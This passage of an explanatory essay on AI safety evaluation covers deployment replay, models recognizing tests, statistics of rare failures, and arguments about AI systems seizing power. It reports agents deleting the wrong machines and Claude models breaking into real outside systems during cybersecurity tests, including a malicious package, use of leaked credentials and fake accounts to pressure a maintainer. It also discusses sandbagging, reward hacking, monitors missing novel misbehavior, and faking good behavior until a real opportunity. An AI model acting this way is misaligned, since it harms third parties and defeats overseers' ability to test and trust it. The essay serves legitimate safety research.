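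The researchers tried this on about 120,000 records of work that OpenAI employees had done with Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model the original record, a copy of the code as it was then, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. If the new model issues a command that the old one also issued, the simulating model can return the recorded result. If the command is new, the simulating model can often run it in the copied code. The original record becomes less useful once the new model approaches the task differently.

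To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also a language model, a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%.

Comparing failure rates is more informative than checking whether a judge can tell the endings apart, because the judge could miss a small difference that triggers a rare failure. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex tasks, its rates of misbehavior were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

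Later results also support the method. In simulated coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took severely misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of the model, it saw an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user authorized an agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them and deleted three others instead.

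OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehavior and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one about 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for Astra, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it could detect some difference. Astra also mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original records, which came from a mixture of models.

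OpenAI treats these results as evidence about its own internal use and warns against reading them as a direct measure of safety outside the company. Its employees are unusual users, and the sample includes only tasks whose conversation and files the researchers could recover. Work that altered a live database or a customer's account is probably harder to reconstruct, and mistakes in such work can be especially harmful.

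### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside evaluators can't replay private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether they could use the public WildChat dataset instead. They had recent OpenAI models write a new final reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of misbehavior with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

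There was good reason to expect failure. The conversations date from 2023 and early 2024, when people were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. About two-thirds contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Forecasts from WildChat had a mean error of 2.44-fold for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent private conversations. In about 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave less. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the one in deployment. So for many ordinary failures, two or three years of change in what people ask seems to have only moderately affected how often a model fails.

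WildChat was a much poorer guide to failures that depend on tools or long tasks, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished the work. In an analysis that also included two older models, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in six such categories as in the rest. They also give a mean error of only 3.6-fold across all the misalignment categories, so they must have calculated the 37-fold figure differently from their other averages. The larger errors probably come from a lack of overlap, since a collection of short chats contains almost no cases in which an agent could falsely report the result of an hour's work.

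Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning, which the graders use to judge whether the model is being deceptive. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the mean error for misalignment categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied by category, and the error increased most for forecasts of concealed uncertainty.

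Public conversations also allow comparisons between models from different companies, which cannot share their users' data with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehavior in artificial conversations, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical.

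This agreement could mean that everyday chats reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that common faults, such as overcompliance and made-up facts, may largely determine the Petri scores too. In that case, the agreement would be weak evidence about serious misbehavior.

### What a replayed sample leaves out

The main study includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise and API requests. It also excludes Codex, except in the separate test of simulated tools. If a hospital builds a GPT model into its own software through the API, the sample contains none of its requests. Reweighting the sample can't supply them, but the hospital could replay its own records if it has kept them and patient privacy allows it.

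Each replay also starts from a conversation that includes the old model's replies, and it stops after one new reply. A new model might have asked a question three messages earlier and changed the course of the conversation. In preliminary experiments, the researchers simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts.

That is reassuring about the forecasts, but some failures become visible only over several turns. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a user who asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, the model's code removed entire rows, and the mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained. In another conversation, the model ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help, which was irritating only because it was repeated. Comparing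 forecasts with real rates wouldn't reveal that such failures are being missed, because the grader checks only a single reply for misbehavior both before and after release.

The comparison can miss the grader's mistakes in the same way. If the grader overlooks half of all failures in both the replayed and the real conversations, the forecast will match the measured rate, but both will be half the true rate.

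False alarms are a particular problem for rare behaviors. Suppose 5 in 100,000 replies contain a failure, and the grader flags all of them but also flags 10 in every 100,000 harmless replies. It will report about 15 cases per 100,000 replies, and about two-thirds will be false. OpenAI suspected this kind of problem in its forecasts for GPT-5.5, where removing personal details from conversations may have made true statements look fabricated.

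New kinds of failure are harder to grade than familiar ones. In a test of its monitor for coding agents, OpenAI removed the description of each known kind of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions to see how it would handle unfamiliar misbehavior. The monitor rated fewer than half of the severe cases as severe, though it gave 95% of them at least the next-lower rating. At the time, OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed cases rated severe.

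Sample size sets another limit, since OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Forecasts above that threshold may still depend on very few cases. The simulation's forecast rate for extremism, 1.3 per 100,000, corresponds to two or three replies in a sample of 200,000 conversations.

A larger sample would not help with requests that people have not yet made. If a company gives its new model access to users' bank accounts, the company can provide the same tool in the replay. But the recorded users didn't know the tool would exist, so hardly any of them will have asked the model to pay a bill.

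The researchers say their results should not be read as evidence of robustness to step changes in a model's affordances. The releases they studied were successive models in the same chat product, mostly a few months apart, so the 2.5-fold figure cannot be used to estimate how much conversations would shift after a major new tool was added.

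## Models that can tell a test from real use

Even when a test matches deployment in its tasks, users and tools, the model may recognize it as a test. Researchers call this recognition, and a model's reasoning about it, "evaluation awareness". If a model behaves differently when it takes a case to be a test, its test and deployment cases are not exchangeable, even if everything else matches.

### How recognition affects a failure rate

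Suppose a model takes a share $q$ of test cases for tests, and a share $q'$ of real cases. It fails at rate $f_1$ on the cases it takes for tests and at rate $f_0$ on the others. If the cases are otherwise exchangeable, then

$$\text{failure rate in use} - \text{failure rate in tests} = (q - q')(f_0 - f_1).$$

The difference between failure rates in tests and in real use disappears if the model can't tell the two apart ($q = q'$) or if it behaves the same way in both ($f_0 = f_1$). The formula does not include how often the model mentions noticing a test. The difference can be positive or negative. A model that is more careful during tests will fail more often in use, while a model that acts recklessly in tests because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters will fail less often.

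Suppose a model classifies 99% of tests and 5% of real cases as tests, and never fails in 3,000 tests. It classified only about 30 of those tests as real use, so at 95% confidence its failure rate could be as high as about 10% on cases it classifies as real, and about 9.5% in use overall. If the model could not tell tests from real use, the upper bound would be 0.1%. The higher bounds again describe a worst case, because many models may behave much the same whether or not they recognize a test.

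### What blinding hides in a drug trial

Drug trials have a similar problem with people. Patients who know they are getting a new drug may report less pain or stop taking other medicines, so investigators often use blinding, which conceals who is getting the drug and who the placebo. The drug itself doesn't need blinding, because it acts the same way whatever the patient knows. A language model is the thing being tested, like the drug, but it can respond to signs of the test, as a patient can.

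Blinding in clinical trials also conceals less than AI evaluators would need to. Participants may not know which treatment they are getting, but they usually know they are in a trial, because they agreed to join it. If that knowledge affects both groups equally, the effect cancels when investigators subtract one group's average outcome from the other's. A safety test usually produces a single failure rate, so any effect of the model detecting the test stays in the result. To make the test resemble later use, evaluators would have to conceal the test itself.

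### How often models recognize tests

OpenAI measured test recognition as part of its work on deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares GPT-5.2's real conversations with replayed ones and with six sets of traditional tests. Two of these sets test for alignment problems, one for scheming and the other for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The other four measure ability in coding, mathematics and answering questions.

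The researchers used three measures. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify each run as a test or real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's own reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process.

| Runs | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
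| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The copy classified nearly all the traditional tests correctly. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. These results show that ordinary tests are easy to recognize, but not whether GPT-5.2 could recognize a carefully disguised one.

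The study's replayed conversations come closest to a disguised test, and the copy classified them as tests no more often than it did real conversations. GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested more often in OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, which suggests that tests of agents are harder to disguise.

Asking a model whether it is being tested may suggest that it is. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, avoided asking by examining the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model that is now far out of date. They averaged this activity over test contexts and over deployment contexts, and used the difference between the averages as a "probe" that scores how test-like a new prompt is. Given one test prompt and one deployment prompt, the probe they chose scored the test prompt higher about 82% of the time. Scoring by prompt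 length alone did so 58% of the time, and a random probe 52%.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four datasets for studying deception. It classified all the prompts in a dataset about insider trading as test-like, as well as 94% of those in one about deliberate underperformance and 81% of those in one about role-playing. It classified only 37% of the prompts in the fourth dataset as test-like, perhaps because they were short and described realistic situations.

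Newer models can recognize more elaborate tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from deployment data when asked. Two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in these scenarios. AISI calls this encouraging, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognized the test.

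### Saying so and acting on it

A model that can recognize a test may not mention it. A copy of GPT-5.2, asked to classify finished reward-hacking runs, labeled every one a test, but GPT-5.2's own reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. GPT-5.2 may have noticed without saying so, or it may not have noticed, since classifying a finished run on request is a different task from spotting a test while working on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts.

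A model may mention in its reasoning that it could be in a test, but this does not show that the thought affected its behavior. In OpenAI's study, such reasoning seemed to affect GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. But a judgment based on the model's reasoning can't establish what the model would have done without the thought of a test. To find that out, researchers have to change the signs of a test and see whether the behavior changes.

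Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to underperform on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. When they added words to the prompt suggesting that the model was in deployment, it regained 83% of the lost accuracy and scored about 51%. This shows that such words can change what a model does. It is not evidence that a model would underperform in tests of its own accord, because the researchers had told this one to do so.

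They also altered the model's internal activity directly. Pushing it along the directions their probes had found restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy, so a distinction that researchers can read inside a model may have little influence on its behavior. Adjusting other internal features restored up to 25%, but a feature associated with Japanese emoticons restored almost 22%, which makes it doubtful that evaluation awareness explains the recovery.

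### Real systems that models called simulations

In 2026, some cybersecurity tests accidentally gave models access to the real internet, which let researchers study the opposite mistake, in which a model treats a real system as part of a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Each began as an exercise to find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

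In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. One leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model's reasoning mostly described its surroundings as a simulation. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the attacks to a belief that the targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

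Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that the systems were real when it saw each piece alone. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results its tools had returned during the incident, one at a time, and the copies labeled 79% as likely to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly labeled only about 1% that way, described 72% as simulated, and did not address the question for the rest. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 also come from a fresh copy with no task of its own, so they may be a poor guide to what a model concludes in the middle of a long task.

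Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing the evidence. In reruns from just before the model committed to publishing the package, it said the target might be real about 11% of the time without added signs of a real system and 88% of the time with them. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns either way.

Mythos 5 changed its behavior when the researchers added a more explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. It never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

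Other models responded to different information. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. It acted against the company in 69% of reruns, and in 67% when it was shown a record that the company had existed for years. A banner forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading pages and data. A note from the operator reduced it to zero. An evaluator who measured only whether Opus 4.7 believed the target was real would have missed the effect of the banner and the note.

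An internal research model stopped attacking after it recognized a real company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the name with a fictitious one. When they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, it stopped every time. It stopped 14% of the time after a neutral statement and never after a statement that the situation was simulated. This is fairly direct evidence that a stated conclusion can control what a model does next. But the researchers supplied that conclusion, and the Mythos 5 reruns suggest that ordinary evidence may not be enough for a model to reach it.

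### What newer models do in a simulation

Anthropic also built simulated exercises that the models could not solve within the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only when they said the environment was simulated. Because they were right, the exercises can't show how often these two models would harm a real system.

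If the models' behavior does depend on this judgment, the important figure for real use is how often they mistake a real system for a simulation. Suppose a model takes harmful action in half of the cases it judges to be simulated and in no others. If it recognizes every simulated exercise, its measured rate of harmful action is 50%. If it mistakes 2% of similar real cases for simulations, its rate across all such real cases is 1%. But this estimate would be too low if the model tends to call a target simulated *because* it is already inclined to attack. The label would then be a justification for the attack, and an error rate measured on harmless tasks would not apply.

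Apart from recognition, Anthropic's tests also differed from the incidents in the kind of exercise involved. The company says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that contained mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. This failure of overlap would have left the tests uninformative about such cases even if Mythos 5 had been unable to recognize a test.

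### The AI Security Institute's replay

AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, but its testers had deliberately provided internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute also disables some safety filters to find out what models can do. Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. The researchers are not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

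*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes replaying the scenario in a simulation. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not lower how often it attacked. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) add that the model frequently attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, although the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

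Telling Mythos 5 that the target was real did not change its behavior in the replays, which is evidence against the simple explanation that it attacked only because it thought no real people were involved. This doesn't show that belief had no effect, because Mythos 5 may not have believed the statement. It frequently reasoned that the people were part of the simulation, as in fact they were. Its answers to direct questions don't settle the matter, because such answers depended on the wording in Anthropic's experiments. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was private, compared with 13% otherwise.

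AISI's result also seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one explicit line stopped the upload, but the tasks and wording were different. The position of a statement can also matter. In Anthropic's reruns, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

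If Mythos 5 attacks equally often whether it believes the target is real or simulated, then $f_0 = f_1$, and its attack rate in a simulation is a reasonable guide to real cases of the same kind. The finding would reflect badly on the model but make tests of it more informative, though not tests of other models. AISI reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay and said more often that they were in a test. Their lower attack rate could therefore come from better behavior in general or from recognizing the test.

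Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is sensible because Mythos 5 also described real systems as simulations. Good behavior in a test that the model recognizes is weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently when it takes a situation to be real or when a rare opportunity arises that the test did not include.

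## Rare and dangerous situations that tests cannot sample

A test can miss an important situation because the situation is too rare to appear in a sample of practical size, or because evaluators cannot create it without risking the harm they want to prevent. Larger samples and better statistics help with the first problem but not the second, because evaluators have to leave those situations out on purpose.

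### How little clean tests reveal about low failure rates

Evaluators sometimes want to know which of two failure rates a model has, for example whether a new safeguard has halved the old rate. Kaur measures the evidence by comparing how probable the test result would be under each rate. For 520 independent prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, and rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the comparison is

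$$\frac{(1-0.0005)^{520}}{(1-0.001)^{520}} \approx \frac{0.77}{0.59} \approx 1.3.$$

A clean result is only 1.3 times as probable under the lower rate as under the higher one. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 56%.

For small rates, the number of clean prompts needed to favor a failure rate of $p/2$ over $p$ by a factor of $K$ is roughly $2 \ln K / p$, so a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts. Kaur's figures show how quickly the numbers grow:

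| Failure rate to compare with half that rate | Clean prompts for a factor of 2 | For a factor of 10 | For a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs evidence that favors safety by a factor of 100. Existing benchmarks can provide that for failures as common as 1%, though 520 prompts without a failure favor a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of only about 14. Even one failure among the 520 would favor the lower rate, because a model that failed 1% of the time would be expected to fail about five times. When the rates are 0.0005% and 0.001%, 520 prompts without a failure favor the lower rate by only about 0.3%, while a single failure would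 favor the higher rate by a factor of almost 2.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A chatbot that handled a billion conversations would fail this way about 100 times, but a simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. Evaluators would need about 30 million conversations without the failure to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli found the same statistical problem with flight control software.

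A skilled search for failures can provide more evidence than passive sampling. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the result favors the model being acceptable by a factor of 9. That is as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would provide when comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign's success rates were 90% and 85%, the factor would be only 1.5. Evaluators therefore have to try the campaign on a model known to have the flaw, which they seldom report doing.

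### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that produced a harmless answer may still have had, say, a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful one. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small sample can show how fast these highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

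To make a forecast, evaluators estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each query in a sample and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ reaches, the line is

$$\ln \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b.$$

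Evaluators then extend the line to values of $n$ much larger than the sample. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect the highest scores to follow a straight line.

For example, suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the top one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and the top one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight-line extrapolation shrinks it by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore about 0.2% for the top query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top query in 100,000, although the evaluators may not have seen any harmful answers.

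Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

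The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale, so some must have been wrong by far more than tenfold. To save computation, this experiment measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence and left out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from the now far outdated Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only about 1.5-fold.

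This method is a good answer to the problem of sample size because it uses information that a count of failures leaves out. But like the simplest test, it assumes that test queries and later queries come from one distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens if they differ. They hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users may use it in new settings. Their longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the sample, far short of the billions that a popular model handles.

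Estimating elicitation probabilities by brute force is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost by altering a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then correcting for the alteration. If $q(x)$ is the altered model's probability of giving answer $x$, $p(x)$ is the original model's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

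$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i).$$

If the altered model produces a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With this method, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

Another of their experiments shows why such estimates are needed. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave its single most predictable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

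Wording also mattered. Another small model, Phi-4, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The worst of 25 rewordings, none designed as an attack, raised that chance to 19%. The risk measured for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk of the same request when users phrase it in many ways.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to accurately forecast the worst risk among queries they had held back. But they had divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, which made the held-back queries exchangeable with the others and must have put versions of nearly every request in both parts.

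Newer models show how much can depend on this. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models respond to randomly generated prompts with extremely long answers, of at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in most tests. They started with 1,000 prompts, kept the tenth with the longest answers, explored similar prompts, and repeated the process. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they made three such cuts, after which about a third of the remaining prompts produced answers over the limit. The estimated probability was therefore

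$$0.1^3 \times 0.335 \approx 0.03\%.$$

Eshra and colleagues generated the prompts with the vocabulary of a second language model. Using a different second model could change the estimate by a factor of up to 100. For one Nvidia model, the probability of an extremely long answer was 55% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another. They therefore warn against treating their figures as estimates of how common the behavior is in deployment.

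OpenAI's researchers suggest a remedy that stays closer to real use: deliberately include more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correct for the oversampling. If a failure occurred once in 10 million conversations, and always within a recognizable 0.1% of them, its rate within that group would be 1 in 10,000. About 30,000 failure-free conversations from the group would then provide as much evidence as 30 million failure-free conversations chosen at random. This reduction depends on knowing which kinds of conversations contain the failures. Like any replay of older conversations, the remedy could also miss failures that depend on a new affordance.

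### Options too dangerous to offer in a test

To see whether an agent deletes a hospital's records, evaluators have to give it a copy, because a failure with the only copy would destroy the records. The test then contains no case in which deletion would be irreversible, and repeating it would not add one, so overlap between test and deployment conditions fails at any sample size.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), applies this reasoning to AI systems that might seize power from people. He calls a situation a "dangerous input" if it gives a system a real option to seize power with some chance of success. Developers can't test whether a system will reject that option without risking that it will accept, and if it does, they may never be able to correct the mistake. They therefore have to predict its behavior on dangerous inputs from its behavior on safe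 ones, and the prediction has to be right the first time. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

He doesn't think the problem is hopeless on its own. He is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although Bob has never had it, and engineers got the moon landing right on the first attempt. A system also only has to reject the dangerous options it will meet, not every imaginable one.

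Several things make the prediction harder for advanced AI. Evaluators may misjudge a system's behavior even on safe inputs, or recognize bad behavior without being able to correct it. They also cannot test some harmless situations, such as tasks that take many months. Researchers still understand little about how a model makes decisions. A system might also behave well to gain access to dangerous options later. Safe inputs become scarcer as systems become more capable, because a system good enough at hacking could turn ordinary computer access into a dangerous option.

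### What could support the step from safe to dangerous

Carlsmith breaks the task into four parts. Developers have to get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs, make sure it isn't faking this, rule out other reasons it might behave differently on dangerous inputs, and give it instructions that forbid seizing power. He expects the instructions to be comparatively easy to write and considers faking the hardest problem.

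One way to detect faking is to test a system with a dangerous option that appears real but isn't. A perfect imitation would restore overlap between test and deployment, because a system can respond to danger only through the information it receives, and that information would be the same in both.

Carlsmith thinks imitating dangerous situations in tests would solve much of the problem if it worked in general, but he doesn't count on it. A system more intelligent than its evaluators may see through the imitation, and current models already recognize many tests. Some situations, such as a world transformed by new technology, may also be much easier to recognize as fake than to fake well. Researchers might get around this if they learn to read and directly edit a system's internal picture of its surroundings.

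If a system isn't faking, developers can study how its behavior carries over from one safe setting to another. In Carlsmith's example, a button gives an AI system more computing power, which would help with almost any task, and developers train the system not to press it. They have never tested the system with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can first exclude fans of the Jets, Patriots and Bills from the training, then check that the system still doesn't press the button when it meets them. Success with these groups would be a strong reason to expect success with Dolphins fans.

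The number of successful checks adds little to that confidence. If the three groups were a random sample of possible changes of setting, three successes would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with the behavior failing in up to 63% of other changes. The confidence comes mainly from knowing that the team a person supports has nothing to do with whether a system presses a button. Developers have no comparable knowledge about the change from safe to dangerous inputs. Carlsmith accepts this limit, and says that real power might corrupt a system or reveal weaknesses in its motives that earlier situations never exposed, and that harmless versions of these effects may leave out what matters.

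He also advises developers to increase a system's capabilities while it has only safe inputs, test it again, and then leave it unchanged when they give it dangerous options. He compares this to predicting whether a kind and honest person would rob someone if given the chance, which is easier than predicting what that person would do after also taking a drug that greatly increased their intelligence. Keeping the system unchanged makes its behavior easier to predict, but the new options can still bring out behavior that no test has shown.

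### Whether lesser situations are informative

The opposing view is that developers already observe models in a huge number of situations with smaller temptations, such as opportunities to lie, cheat or exceed their permissions, and that a model which behaves well in these will probably behave well when more is at stake. One objection is that models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. The forum post *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) responds that people can read the models' reasoning and that this reasoning is mostly honest.

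Carlsmith himself has some sympathy with this side. His later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He points out that image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, yet can be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike those they were trained on. Motives that are strange by human standards might similarly lead to safe behavior in new situations. He is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives in systems more intelligent than people.

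The comparison with Bob also has a weakness. Many people have had the chance to kill a friend and very few have done it, so the prediction about Bob is based on a long record of people like him in that situation. There is no such record of advanced AI systems with a real chance to seize power.

The record in less dangerous situations is not entirely reassuring either, since Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. If good behavior when the stakes are low is evidence about behavior when they are high, these incidents are evidence too. They may be weak evidence, because Carlsmith doubts that a system that cheats on tasks would necessarily try to take over the world. But the same doubt applies to good behavior, which may not carry over to high-stakes situations.

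The two sides disagree about whether a model that would misuse a real opportunity would also give itself away in situations without one. Kaur's method shows why this matters. Suppose a developer starts with a 5% probability that a model behaves well only because it has never had a real opportunity. If such a model would never give itself away in safe tests, a clean record is equally probable whether or not the good behavior is dependable, so the probability stays at 5% even after a million clean tests. If it would give itself away once in every 10,000 tests, a clean record of 30,000 tests is about 20 times as probable if the good behavior is dependable, and the probability falls to roughly 0.3%.

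According to the argument from honest reasoning, a model waiting for its chance to seize power would sometimes reveal this in what it writes. That is plausible for a model that needs to reason in words and isn't good at hiding its intentions, but less convincing for a more capable model. The argument also does not apply if the motive to seize power would arise only once the opportunity was real, since the model's earlier reasoning would then contain no sign of it.

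Researchers can investigate part of this disagreement by experiment. Carlsmith suggests training models to fake good behavior and studying them. Researchers could train 100 such models to misuse a harmless option only when it was real, give the models to evaluators who didn't know what to look for, and count how many the evaluators caught. This would provide the known-flaw comparison that Kaur requires for a red-team campaign. It would be less informative about models that had learned to fake good behavior by themselves, because those might hide it better.

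## Statistical methods that need less than exchangeability

Most differences between testing and use are less extreme than a system's first real chance to seize power. The mix of tasks changes, or users' requests drift over several months. Statistical methods can handle some of these changes without full exchangeability, but they differ in what they assume instead. Importance weighting makes one of the strongest assumptions, that the model still behaves the same way on each kind of case. Sequential tests assume nothing about later cases, but they can detect a change only after it has begun.

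### Importance weighting

Importance weighting makes the same adjustment as the transport formula, applied to individual test cases. If a kind of case $x$ makes up a share $P(x)$ of the tests and $Q(x)$ of later use, each test of that kind gets the weight $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$. The estimated failure rate in use is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\, y_i,$$

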